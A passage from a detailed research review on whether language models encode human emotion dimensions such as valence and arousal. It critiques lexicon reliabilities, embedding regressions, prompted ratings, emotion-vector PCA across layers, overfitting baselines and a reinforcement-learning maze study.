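These are split-half reliabilities. The researcher divides the ratings at random into two halves, calculates every word's score from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Reliability limits how well any prediction can do:

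highest possible correlation ≈ √reliability.

For Warriner and colleagues' list, the limit on a prediction's correlation with the ratings is .96 for valence and .83 for arousal. If the published reliabilities describe half-sized groups of raters, the full list is more reliable and the limit for arousal rises to about .90. A prediction can exceed the limit only by reproducing the errors in the list.

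Two reliable lists can still measure different things. Mohammad calculated that the 2013 and 2018 lists correlate at .81 for valence, .62 for arousal and only .33 for dominance. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the disagreement on dominance. Warriner and colleagues asked how controlled or in control a word made people feel, whereas Mohammad asked which words were associated with being powerful or weak. For example, people would associate "tyrant" with being powerful, but may well feel controlled when they read it.

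Dominance ratings also correlate with valence ratings, at .72 in the 2013 list and .49 in the 2018 list. The 2013 correlation is nearly as high as the reliability of that list's dominance ratings. A model could therefore appear to encode dominance when it only encodes valence, especially if the researcher tests it on the older list.

### Predictions from static embeddings

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words it occurs with. The simplest way to predict a word's rating from these vectors is to use the ratings of its nearest neighbors. Bestgen and Vincze (2012), as described by Warriner and colleagues, averaged the ANEW ratings of the 30 rated words closest to each target word. Their estimates correlated with human ratings at .71 for valence, .56 for arousal and .60 for dominance.

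Another approach, semantic projection, builds an axis from antonyms. If p is the average vector for a few pleasant words and n the average for a few unpleasant ones, the valence score of word w is

s(w) = w · (p − n) / ‖p − n‖.

Semantic projection places words along an axis between two antonyms, such as "calm" and "excited" for arousal. It doesn't fit anything to the human ratings, so a good correlation can't come from overfitting, but the axis depends on which antonyms the researcher picks.

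Regression usually predicts ratings better because it uses thousands of them to choose the axis. Hollis and colleagues (2017) fitted a linear regression from Google's widely used word2vec embeddings to Warriner and colleagues' 2013 ratings, and it also predicted ratings for words they had left out of the fitting. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (Martínez, Molero and colleagues, 2024) reports that the regression's estimates correlated with the 2013 ratings at .84 for valence and .68 for arousal, and with the 2018 ratings at .81 and .71.

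*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) did something similar with GloVe, another set of static embeddings, and got .73 for valence, .58 for arousal and .67 for dominance. People's valence ratings alone predict their dominance ratings at .72, so the dominance result doesn't show that GloVe encodes control separately from valence. The words at the two ends of the fitted dominance axis also suggest that it reflects valence, with "wonderful", "fantastic" and "professionalism" at one end and "plague", "ghastly" and "suicidal" at the other. A test for control itself would need to remove valence from both the ratings and the vectors, then check how well the vectors still predict the ratings.

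### Asking a model for ratings

Researchers can ask a chat model to rate words directly. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) did this for 151 emotion words from Russell, probably the 1977 list. The rank correlations between the model's ratings and human ratings were .89 for valence (pleasantness), .66 for arousal and .68 for dominance.

Some disagreements are about what a word means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the valence of "controlling" is .74 in the human ratings and .16 in the model's. The human raters may have been thinking of how it feels to be in control, whereas the model's score would fit the sense in "a controlling boss". The dominance of "loved" is .41 in the human ratings and .82 in the model's.

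Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the words in the 2013 list from 1 to 9, giving it three example words for each end of the scale. Its valence ratings correlated with the 2013 and 2018 lists at .90 and .87, and its arousal ratings at .74 and .81. They calculated that the two human lists correlate with each other at only .68 for arousal, so GPT-4o's ratings were closer to each list than the lists were to each other. This doesn't require GPT-4o to have better insight into arousal than people, because each list contains its own errors and quirks of wording, and an estimate that captures what the lists share can be closer to both. On a third human list, from 2019, GPT-4o did no better than people. Its arousal ratings correlated with that list at .56, compared with .61 and .54 for the other two human lists.

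Smaller models predict human ratings less well. Sun and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to rate 44,728 words and compared the answers with Mohammad's 2025 list. The correlations ranged from .80 to .86 for valence and from .44 to .55 for arousal.

### Fitting axes to 27 emotions

All of these ratings come from a model's answers. To find out whether its activations also contain them, Sun and colleagues started from GoEmotions, the collection of labeled Reddit comments, and kept only comments with exactly one label. They ran these through the model, recorded the activation at each comment's last token, and averaged the activations for each of the 27 emotions. They then subtracted the average for neutral comments:

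v(e) = h̄(e) − h̄(neutral).

The neutral baseline doesn't affect the later steps, because Sun and colleagues centered the 27 vectors before computing principal components, which cancels the −h̄(neutral) term that all the vectors share. The resulting vectors are centered on the average emotion, like Anthropic's vectors for Claude.

The researchers then used ridge regression to fit one axis to the model's own valence ratings of the 27 labels and another to its arousal ratings, and made the two axes perpendicular. In Llama, the fitted positions correlated with the model's ratings at .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. The correlations were .96 and .79 for Qwen3-8B, and .97 and .81 for Qwen3-14B.

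Predicting valence hardly required fitting, since the first principal component alone, which Sun and colleagues computed without ratings, reached .89 in Llama. No single component came close for arousal, so most of the apparent success in predicting it depends on combining several.

The arousal ratings are also lopsided. GoEmotions has no label for calm, serenity or boredom, and Llama rated 24 of the 27 labels above zero, relief at zero, and only sadness (−.60) and disappointment (−.47) below zero. Those two emotions account for 58% of the variance in the ratings. A direction that only separated them from the other 25 would correlate with the ratings at .79. The .87 correlation could therefore largely reflect a direction for sadness and disappointment rather than a general arousal axis.

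Sun and colleagues repeated the fit with human ratings from the 2025 lexicon as targets. The correlation for arousal rose from .87 to .95 in Llama, from .79 to .83 in Qwen3-8B and from .81 to .87 in Qwen3-14B. The valence direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above .9 between the two versions at every layer. The result therefore does not depend on using the model's own ratings, but the fit could still be spurious because the regression used only 27 labels.

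### How well would random numbers do?

A regression with many predictors and few data points fits well even if the predictors are useless. Suppose the ratings had nothing to do with the emotion vectors. After centering, the 27 ratings sum to zero, so they have 26 dimensions in which to vary. A regression on k components can reproduce any part of the ratings that lies in the k dimensions those components span. A random set of ratings has, on average, k/26 of its variance there. In general, for n labels,

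expected R² = k / (n − 1).

The formula is exact for ordinary regression on any set of vectors when the ratings are shuffled at random among the emotions. The last column below is the square root of the expected R².

| Components used | Expected R² by chance | Roughly equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .04 | .20 |
| 5 | .19 | .44 |
| 10 | .38 | .62 |
| 15 | .58 | .76 |
| 20 | .77 | .88 |

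Sun and colleagues don't state the number of components or the strength of the ridge penalty, and they describe no test on held-out labels. With 10 components, shuffled ratings would produce a correlation as high as .87 well under 1% of the time. With 20 components and no penalty, they would produce about .87. The penalty makes the regression less flexible, so the true baseline is lower than the table suggests, but how much lower is unknown.

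A good remedy would be to fit the axes on 26 emotions and predict the 27th, repeating this for each emotion. Another would be to shuffle the ratings a few thousand times and refit the axes each time. Both take little compute. Valence would almost certainly pass, given how well a single component predicts it, but arousal might not, particularly when sadness is left out.

Overfitting is a much smaller concern for the static embeddings, because the regressions used 13,789 words. With that many words, even 300 random predictors, one for each dimension of the word2vec vectors, would explain only about 2% of the variance in the ratings.

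### The test on 44,728 words

Sun and colleagues tested their axes on new material. They projected Llama's activations for single words from the 2025 lexicon onto the axes and compared the positions with human ratings. The best layers reached correlations of .71 for valence and .23 for arousal, which correspond to about 50% and 5% of the variance. The researchers point out that both correlations are highly significant, but with 44,728 words, a correlation of .05 would also be highly significant.

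A valence axis fitted to 27 labels, using activations from Reddit comments, strongly predicts how people rate the valence of tens of thousands of isolated words, most of which don't name emotions. The arousal axis predicts ratings weakly enough to cast doubt on what it represents.

| Method | Human ratings | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, fitted to the ratings (*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*) | 2013 list | .73 | .58 | .67 |
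| word2vec, fitted to the ratings (in Martínez and colleagues) | 2013 list | .84 | .68 | – |
| Prompted model (*Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models*) | 151 emotion words | .89 | .66 | .68 |
| GPT-4o, prompted (Martínez and colleagues) | 2018 list | .87 | .81 | – |
| Llama and Qwen3, prompted (Sun and colleagues) | 2025 list | .80–.86 | .44–.55 | – |
| Llama activations, axes fitted to 27 labels (Sun and colleagues) | 2025 list | .71 | .23 | – |

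*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also found information about valence and arousal in language models. It built a three-dimensional map of emotion words from features of the models' activations, and each dimension correlated significantly with both valence and arousal. These correlations don't show that valence and arousal have separate axes.

### Why is arousal harder to predict?

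One reason arousal is harder to predict than valence is that people disagree more about it. In Warriner and colleagues' English data, the ratings of a typical word had a standard deviation of 2.30 for arousal and 1.68 for valence. Arousal ratings also agree less across studies in Chinese and Spanish. *Unveiling the intensity–ambiguity relationships among affective and lexico-semantic variables in Chinese characters* compared its ratings with two earlier sets and found correlations of about .8 for valence but only .51 and .55 for arousal. In Spanish, *When the meaningless make sense* found agreement with earlier ratings of .93 for valence and .75 for arousal.

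Disagreement among raters limits how well any method can predict the ratings in the 2013 list, but it can't explain Sun and colleagues' result of .23, because the arousal ratings in the 2025 lexicon have a reliability of .98.

Sun and colleagues blame missing context, arguing that arousal depends on a situation that an isolated word cannot supply, while valence is a more stable part of a word's meaning. This is plausible in general, since "fire" can refer to a cozy evening or an emergency, but the human raters also saw isolated words. GPT-4o received the words without surrounding text too and reached .81 on the 2018 list, and the static embeddings, which cannot take context into account, reached .58 and .68. Much of what people report about a word's arousal must therefore be recoverable from the word alone.

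Context may still matter because Sun and colleagues learned their axes from the ends of Reddit comments and then applied them to single words, and an axis may not transfer from one to the other. The valence axis did transfer, however, so this explanation works only if the arousal axis transfers less easily.

The more likely problem is that arousal is spread thinly over many directions. In the GloVe study, the method selected 18 components for valence and 80 for arousal. If something similar holds for Llama, 27 labels, only two of them with negative arousal, are far too few to find the right combination of directions.

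A linear direction may also miss part of arousal. In the 2013 ratings, arousal rises with valence among pleasant words (r = .27) and falls as valence increases among unpleasant ones (r = −.29). A linear valence axis cannot capture this weak V-shaped relationship.

One could test this by fitting an arousal axis to Llama's activations for half of the 44,728 words and using it to predict the ratings of the other half. If the correlation rose to .6 or more, that would mean Llama encodes arousal but the 27 Reddit labels were not enough to recover it. If it stayed near .2, the problem would be with the activations, or at least with reading them from a single word.

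### Could the models have memorized the ratings?

The human emotion ratings are freely available online, so a language model may have seen them during training. If it memorized them, it could repeat them on request without representing how emotions relate to each other.

The table in Martínez and colleagues' study includes an example of memorization. Plisiecki and Sobieszek had trained a version of GPT-3 on the 2013 ratings. Its arousal estimates correlated with those ratings at .92, which is above the limit set by the ratings' reliability, so it must have learned some of their errors. Its correlations with the 2018 and 2019 lists were only .69 and .60, almost exactly the same as the 2013 ratings' correlations with those lists. GPT-4o's correlation with the 2013 arousal ratings was .74, well below the limit, and its correlation with the 2018 list was higher. This is evidence against word-for-word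 copying, but GPT-4o could still have learned something from several lists at once.

Llama and Qwen3 are very unlikely to have memorized the arousal ratings in bulk, because their answers would then correlate with the lexicon at more than .55. Memorization is an even less plausible explanation for the valence axis. Having memorized a high score for "kitten" might help a model answer a question about kittens, but it wouldn't obviously arrange the activations for "kitten" along an axis derived from Reddit comments.

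Publication dates allow a stricter test for memorization. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, before Mohammad published about 25,000 new single-word entries in March 2025, so it cannot have trained on the published scores for those words. It could have trained on the roughly 20,000 older ones. If Llama's correlations are about the same for both groups, memorization isn't responsible for them. Lower correlations for the new words would be harder to interpret, because those words are rarer and may be harder to predict for that reason alone. Sun and colleagues report only the combined figures. The dates are less helpful for Qwen3, which came out in 2025.

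The same can be done for GPT-4o with phrases. In 2024, Martínez and colleagues collected its valence and arousal estimates for 63,680 multi-word expressions, when no large-scale human ratings existed to check them against. In 2025, Mohammad published human ratings for about 10,000 phrases from the same source list.

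## Is valence the main axis of a model's emotion space?

In the studies so far, valence is usually the largest single axis among the emotion vectors, but it accounts for less of the difference between emotions than this suggests. Its rank also depends on the layer and on which emotions the researcher chose. Being able to predict valence from a model's activations doesn't show that valence dominates them.

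### Valence before emotion vectors

Osgood's evaluation factor has a counterpart in static word embeddings. Hollowell reports that Hollis and Westbury (2016) found valence, but not arousal, among their leading principal components.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 units came to track valence, or whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached only 92.9%. When the researchers fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, it produced favorable or unfavorable reviews.

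One would most expect this in reviews, because a reviewer's opinion affects almost every sentence. On two tasks further from reviews, including telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the network did not noticeably outperform other unsupervised methods.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small transformers. They derived it from positive and negative adjectives using five methods, including subtracting averages, logistic regression and PCA. In GPT-2's first layer, the five resulting directions had pairwise cosine similarities of .73 to .99, compared with at most .02 for a random direction. Removing the sentiment direction reduced Pythia's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that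 accuracy by 36%, so the model apparently stores a running summary of sentiment at punctuation.

These experiments establish that a sentiment direction exists, but they provide little evidence about whether it is the main axis. The adjectives differed mainly in whether they were positive or negative, so there was little other variation for PCA to detect. The first principal component also wasn't the direction with the most influence on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of real reviews with opposite sentiment, swapped their activations along a single direction, and checked whether the model's classification reversed. It reversed 53.5% of the time for a direction trained for this purpose, but only 12.3% of the time for the first principal component.

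### The first component in Claude and Gemma

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a better test of whether valence ranks first, because its 171 emotions differ in many ways besides pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first principal component (PC1) explained 26% of the variance (27% on some plot labels) and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PCA did not use human ratings, but positions along PC1 correlated at .81 with human ratings of pleasure for the 45 emotions that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 list. Sofroniew and colleagues presented this as a sanity check and expected that a simple embedding model might show similar structure.

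In September 2026, Hollowell published the replication on Gemma 2 27B. It used Anthropic's procedure and the same 45 human ratings, but newly generated stories and neutral dialogues.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, PC1 | 26–27% | 26.7% |
| Share of variance, PC2 | 14–15% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of PC1 with human valence | .81 | .72 |

The lower correlation in Gemma may be due to chance. Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions 10,000 times, and 95% of the resulting correlations fell between .54 and .85, a range that includes Claude's .81. The way the emotions are distributed may also contribute. In Claude's published plot, the most pleasant emotions form a separate group at the far end of PC1, which raises the linear correlation, while Gemma's pleasant emotions are spread more continuously.

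Results from other models are broadly similar, including the .89 that Sun and colleagues found in Llama with only 27 emotions. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used 171 emotions and an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B, and found that PC1 explained 32–39% of the variance across layers 5 to 55.

### Does pretraining alone produce the axis?

The Gemma model in Hollowell's replication is a base model, trained only to predict text. Claude has also been through post-training, in which developers shape an assistant's character and reward some responses over others. That process could plausibly create an axis from good to bad, or enlarge an existing one. Base Gemma has a valence axis without post-training, so pretraining is enough to produce one.

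Comparing Claude with Gemma can't show whether post-training changes the valence axis, because the models come from different developers and differ in architecture and training data. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its own base version, and according to Hollowell the activation patterns correlated at .83 on neutral scenarios and .67 on challenging ones. But they applied the post-trained model's emotion vectors to both versions, which assumes that the directions had stayed the same. A cleaner test, which Hollowell proposes but did not run, would be to extract separate vectors from Gemma 2 27B and its instruction-tuned version.

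Claude's post-training could also have influenced the result, because Claude wrote the stories. If it led Claude to write about pleasant and unpleasant emotions in very different styles, Gemma's activations would reflect those styles. Repeating the extraction with human-written stories would address this.

### A valence axis from a maze

All of these valence axes come from texts about emotions or opinions. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a similar axis using a task with no emotional content. They trained language models by reinforcement learning to move through a maze of emoji tiles. In the main setup, the triangular ruler gave a reward, the card index a penalty, and the receipt a very small penalty for each step. They chose emoji that did not differ in emotional associations. The main model, a small version of Qwen3, received a text description of the neighboring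 tiles at each turn and replied with a compass direction.

After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations over paths ending on each kind of tile. If a(G), a(M) and a(P) are the averages for the rewarded, punished and neutral tiles, the reward and punishment vectors are

v(G) = a(G) − [a(M) + a(P)]/2, and v(M) = a(M) − [a(G) + a(P)]/2.

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Without the neutral tile, they would always be exact opposites, because v(G) would be a(G) − a(M) and v(M) would be a(M) − a(G). Including the neutral tile makes the test informative, but the method still favors opposition, because three equally distant averages would give the vectors a cosine similarity of −.5. A stricter version subtracts only the neutral average from the reward and punishment averages, so three equally distant averages would give +.5. In a discussion of the paper, Han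 reports that the vectors remained nearly opposite under this version too, which is good evidence that reward and punishment are two ends of one axis.

The researchers then extracted emotion vectors using Anthropic's story method and projected them onto the maze axis. Pleasant emotions fell toward the reward end and unpleasant ones toward the punishment end. When they built the axis from the same model's activations before maze training, the emotions showed little of this pattern.

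The paper includes several controls:

- Swapping which emoji the maze rewarded and punished gave the same effects, so the particular symbols were not responsible.
- Adding the trained vectors to a model that had never seen the maze still changed its behavior. The punishment vector, for instance, made its text more negative and its answers less confident.
- The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained.
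- According to the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, most of the effects remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov conclude that maze training uses an axis that already exists in the model. They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

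How closely does this axis match valence? Hollowell cites an R² of .948, but Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that its cosine similarity with PC1 of the emotion vectors is only .12. Both figures can be right if, as seems likely, the R² describes how well the emotions' positions on one axis predict their positions on the other. Suppose the maze axis is

w = .12 × PC1 + .99 × q,

where q is perpendicular to every emotion vector. The projection of any emotion onto w is then exactly .12 times its position on PC1. The two axes would arrange the emotions identically, with an R² of 1, although only 1.4% of the squared length of w lies along PC1. The maze axis therefore seems to contain a valence component along with a great deal that has nothing to do with differences between emotions.

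This is useful evidence that the valence direction isn't just a product of emotional stories, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. In both the original and the maze-trained model, the direction also tracks whether the model has answered math and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence. Williams argues that such a direction could represent preferences, judgments of value or beliefs about whether a goal has been met, rather than anything like pleasure.

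PC1 is similarly ambiguous. In Gemma, its positive end includes "kind" along with "optimistic" and "cheerful", and kindness is more obviously a good quality than a pleasant feeling. PC1 could therefore be closer to Osgood's general evaluation factor than to pleasantness. Words for feelings that are pleasant but unattractive, such as smugness, or unpleasant but often admirable, such as remorse, would help to distinguish the two.

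### How much of the variance is valence?

PC1 in Gemma holds twice as much of the variance among the 171 emotion vectors as the second component. It holds about 45 times as much as it would if the variance were spread evenly over the 170 available dimensions, which would give each component about 0.6%. But nearly three-quarters of the variance lies outside PC1, and the second and third components together hold 25.0%, almost as much as PC1.

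Even that overstates the role of valence, because PC1 isn't the same thing as valence. The share of variance that human valence ratings can account for is

s(1)r(1)² + s(2)r(2)² + s(3)r(3)² + …,

where s(k) is a component's share of the variance and r(k) is its correlation with the ratings. For PC1 in Gemma, this gives .267 × .72², or about 14%. For Claude it gives about 17%. These are rough figures, since the correlations come from 45 words and the variance shares from all 171. Errors in the human ratings also push them down, and valence may account for some variance on other components. Still, a statement such as "valence explains 27% of the variance" treats PC1 as if it were a perfect measure of valence.

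The distinction matters even more when comparing layers. Hollowell repeated the PCA at all 46 layers of Gemma and found that PC1's share peaked at 43.0% in layer 10, fell to about 27% in layers 27–34, and rose again to about 42% at the last layer. The final column below shows the first term of the formula, calculated from the averages for each group of layers.

| Gemma layers | PC1's share of variance | PC1's correlation with valence | Variance linked to valence through PC1 |
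|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 29.1% | .47 | 6% |
| 12–21 | 35.2% | .48 | 8% |
| 22–26 | 29.1% | .69 | 14% |
| 27–34 | 27.1% | .74 | 15% |
| 35–40 | 27.5% | .74 | 15% |
| 41–45 | 31.9% | .65 | 13% |

The last column suggests that valence dominates layers 27–34 the most, although Hollowell describes them as the layers it dominates least because PC1 has its smallest share of the variance there. PC1's share is larger in the earlier layers, but much less of it is related to valence, so the variance linked to valence through PC1 roughly doubles by layers 27–34. It is unclear what else PC1 represents in the earlier layers. It could be some feature of style or vocabulary that differs between the stories for different emotions.

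The remaining variance isn't necessarily organized in a way that matches a human theory. Some of it must be noise or differences in what the stories happen to describe.

### A stable map with a moving axis

The distances between emotions can stay almost the same from layer to layer while the valence direction changes. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two small models. The vectors' PC1 correlated with valence at up to .76 in Apertus-8B and .83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it was high in the first half, and for one of the two sets of stories it fell to near zero by layer 18.

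The overall map in Gemma-4-E4B changed much less. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the model's layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between sets of vectors that equals 1 when they are identical apart from rotation and size. No two layers scored below .73. The researchers conclude that valence information remains even where PC1 stops tracking it.

A small change can have this effect when two components are close in size. Suppose joy, calm, fear and sadness sit near the corners of a square, with valence at ±1.05 and arousal at ±1. PC1 is then valence. If the next layer shrinks valence to ±0.95, PC1 becomes arousal and its correlation with valence drops from 1 to 0, though no distance between two emotions has changed by more than 10%. Something like this may have happened around layer 18, leaving valence a large axis but no longer the largest. Correlating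 the second and third components with valence would be an easy way to check.

The valence direction also changed across layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, its cosine similarity between neighboring layers was at most about .55. In Apertus, using stories Apertus had written, no two layers had a similarity above .49. These low similarities are compatible with a stable map, because a network can rotate a map without changing the distances within it.

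They could also be due to noise, as the researchers acknowledge for Apertus. Each of their vectors came from nine stories, compared with 1,200 in the Claude and Gemma 2 studies. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a concept's vector can vary with the data and with how researchers train the probe. Hollowell has released Gemma 2's vectors for every layer, so anyone could check whether its valence direction turns as much when the vectors are less noisy.

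If the whole map rotates between layers, valence can remain the main axis at every layer, but a direction from one layer may not measure valence at another. If the components change places, valence is the main axis only at some layers. A study that reports a single layer can't detect either change.

### Why would valence come first?

One explanation is that words for pleasant things tend to occur near one another in text, so the vocabulary alone could separate pleasant stories from unpleasant ones. Hollowell tested this by replacing Gemma's activations with its static embeddings, averaged over the same stories. PC1 explained 23.1% of the variance and correlated with human valence at .48. A large first component therefore exists before the model does any computation, but it matches valence much less closely than PC1 at layer 31, which correlates at .72. Measured by the share of variance in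 the human ratings that PC1 explains, the match from word content alone is a little under half as strong as the match at layer 31.

The later layers may improve the match because valence is useful for prediction. Sofroniew and colleagues note that a frustrated customer will write differently from a satisfied one. Their tests show that Claude's emotion vectors depend on more than vocabulary. In one, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose. The sentiment neuron also supports the idea that valence helps prediction, since its network was trained only to predict the next byte.

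But usefulness for prediction doesn't explain why valence has the most variance. A model's output could depend heavily on a component with little variance and only rarely on one with a lot. Tigges and colleagues' experiments with reviews show that sentiment matters when the task is to judge sentiment, but not that it matters more than any other property of an emotion.

The third explanation for valence's rank, and the one that seems most likely, is the word list. Almost any broad list of English emotion words contains many clearly pleasant words, many clearly unpleasant ones, and few neutral ones, so the words already vary widely in valence before the model processes them.

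In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions on the list fall on the negative half of PC1. To test whether the model places emotions further toward the negative end than people would, Hollowell predicted each emotion's position from its human valence rating, using the 161 emotions in Mohammad's 2025 lexicon. The ratings predicted 101 emotions on the negative side, but only 88 were there, so the model showed no such bias. Hollowell reasonably attributes the negative tilt to the word list. However, the list could also be why the axis is so large, which this test doesn't address.

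The list also affects the lengths of the vectors. Longer vectors have more influence on PCA, and in Gemma, length correlates at .41 with position on the valence component. The shortest vectors belong to general words for distress, such as "troubled", "upset" and "bitter". This may be partly because the method subtracts the list's average vector from each word's vector. If the list contains many words for distress, the average will be close to their vectors, and subtracting it will leave them short.

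Valence remains the first principal component in Gemma when the emotion set is smaller, but the word list could still explain this, because a random subset has roughly the same mix of pleasant and unpleasant words as the full list. A better test would repeat the PCA on emotions that vary as little as possible in valence, such as only moderately unpleasant ones. Valence would almost certainly no longer come first. It would be more informative to measure how quickly valence drops as its range narrows, and compare that with how quickly arousal loses its place when its own range is narrowed in the same way. Hollowell's released vectors are enough to run both tests.

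## Is there an arousal axis, and do the emotions form a circle?

Language models represent arousal, but it accounts for much less of their emotion geometry than valence does, and it doesn't always have its own principal component. The evidence that emotions form a circle is weaker. Several studies report something like a circle, but their methods could give similar results even if the model contained none.

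### Does arousal have its own component?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second principal component (PC2) has emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "outraged" at one end and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" at the other. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it correlates at .66 with human arousal ratings for the 45 emotions that have them. Hollowell found a correlation of .67 in Gemma 2 27B, with a 95% interval of .48 to .80. Gemma's PC2 is almost unrelated to valence (−.02), so it isn't a blend of valence and arousal. But it is a small axis. Multiplying its share of the variance by its squared correlation with arousal gives about 6%, compared with 14% for valence on PC1.

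In Llama 3.1-8B, Sun and colleagues got only .54 from the best single component, and concluded that arousal is distributed across the secondary components.

The two results are closer than they look. With 27 emotions, the 95% interval around a correlation of .54 runs from about .20 to .76, which includes the figures for both Claude and Gemma. But the studies also differ in their models, texts and emotions, so Hollowell tried to find out which difference mattered. Skipping the cleanup with neutral dialogues left Gemma's correlation at .62. Switching to Mohammad's 2025 lexicon, which covers 161 of the emotions, gave .64, and the 2013 norms gave .50. The arousal component remained after each of these changes.

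Hollowell drew random sets of 27 from Gemma's 171 emotions and recomputed the components each time. In two-thirds of the sets, arousal moved off PC2. The median correlation fell to .43, and the middle half of the results ran from .19 to .65. A supervised fit on several components still reached .89, close to the .87 that Sun and colleagues got with the same method. Hollowell concludes that the size of the emotion set explains the disagreement.

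That is probably most of the explanation, but the comparison isn't exact. Sun and colleagues looked for the best component, whereas Hollowell's .43 describes PC2 alone, and in some of the random sets PC3 may have captured arousal instead. The composition of the set could also matter as much as its size. A random 27 of Hollowell's emotions will usually include a few calm ones, whereas GoEmotions, the source of Sun and colleagues' labels, has at most one, relief. Drawing sets of 27 and of 100 with the same skewed arousal distribution as GoEmotions would separate the effect of size from that of composition.

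### An axis that turns

PC2 is unstable in Gemma because it explains only slightly more variance than PC3 (13.4% versus 11.6%). When two components are this close, a slightly different list of emotions can rotate them within their shared plane, so that arousal falls partly on each. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the same thing in Claude, where arousal occupied a mixture of PC2 and PC3 that varied by layer.

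Hollowell measured this mixing at several layers. The table shows the size of the correlation with human arousal ratings, ignoring its sign.

| Gemma layer | PC2 alone | PC2 and PC3 combined |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | .41 | .71 |
| 31 | .67 | .75 |
| 40 | .73 | .81 |

Between layers 26 and 31, PC2's correlation with arousal rises by .26, but the plane's rises by only .04. So arousal becomes only slightly easier to recover from the plane, and most of the rise for PC2 comes from PC2 turning toward the arousal direction. If the emotions' positions on the two components are uncorrelated, the angle between PC2 and the arousal direction falls from about 55° at layer 26 to about 27° at layer 31.

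PC2 tracks arousal less consistently in earlier layers. Its correlation with arousal is −.28 at layer 10, .47 at layer 17 and −.41 at layer 26, and is indistinguishable from zero at several other early layers. The correlation stays positive from layer 27 onward and peaks at .74 in layer 38. Hollowell used one sign convention across all layers to make the sign changes visible, but they matter less than the fact that PC1 or PC3 tracks arousal better than PC2 at every layer up to 26. Arousal is also nearly absent from Gemma's static embeddings, so the network has to compute it.

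Hollowell declines to say that the arousal result replicated, even though .67 is almost identical to Claude's .66. The study required each axis to hold up across different numbers of emotions and different depths. Valence did, but arousal failed on both counts, "albeit narrowly". The strength of the arousal axis also changes with the stories a study uses.

This verdict seems right for the claim that PC2 is an arousal axis, but it would be too harsh for the claim that the model represents arousal at all. The plane predicts human arousal ratings at .71 to .81, so it contains a good deal of information about arousal. For the emotions to form Russell's ring, though, arousal must be a dominant dimension as well as a decodable one.

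Experiments on generated text also suggest that arousal is partly separate from valence. Sun and colleagues added their arousal axis to Llama's activations while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, and a second model rated the responses on a five-point scale. Arousal rose by .50 in one direction and fell by .16 in the other, with negligible change in valence. But steering toward pleasantness also raised arousal, by .49, and steering toward unpleasantness raised it by .22. The valence axis can raise arousal about as much as the arousal axis can, but the arousal axis does so while hardly changing valence.

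### A V in three models

If arousal rises toward both ends of the valence axis, the emotions may form a V shape instead of a circle. Choi and Weber report a V in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

In Choi and Weber's MDS maps, two emotions are farther apart the more accurately a classifier separates them. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions extend along two arms, with neutral near the point where the arms meet. They identified this pattern by eye in nearly all of Gemma's layers and in all but the early layers of Mistral.

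Gemma chose the right label for only 19.4% of the GoEmotions comments, Mistral for 13.7% and LLaMA for 21.3%. Guessing among the 28 labels would give 3.6%. These maps use only the comments that a model labeled correctly, and only labels with at least 100 such comments, which left 20 labels for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, including neutral.

This selection affects the shape in at least two ways. Choi and Weber found that misclassified comments lie closer to the boundary between the correct emotion and the one the model chose, so leaving them out removes many in-between cases and makes the emotions look more separate. The cutoff also removed relief from all three models' maps. In Sun and colleagues' study, relief was the only pleasant GoEmotions label that Llama 3.1-8B didn't rate as clearly activated. Without it, the maps lack the pleasant, calm emotion needed to distinguish a ring from a V.

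The maps fitted the human valence and arousal scores in ANEW, which covers 17 of the labels, better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 (including the last 14) and 34 of LLaMA's 80. This is good evidence that the maps resemble human ratings, but not that they contain arousal. Suppose a map reproduced valence perfectly and had no second dimension. If the human ratings varied equally on both axes, the map would still explain half of their variance:

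R² = Var(valence) / [Var(valence) + Var(arousal)] = .5.

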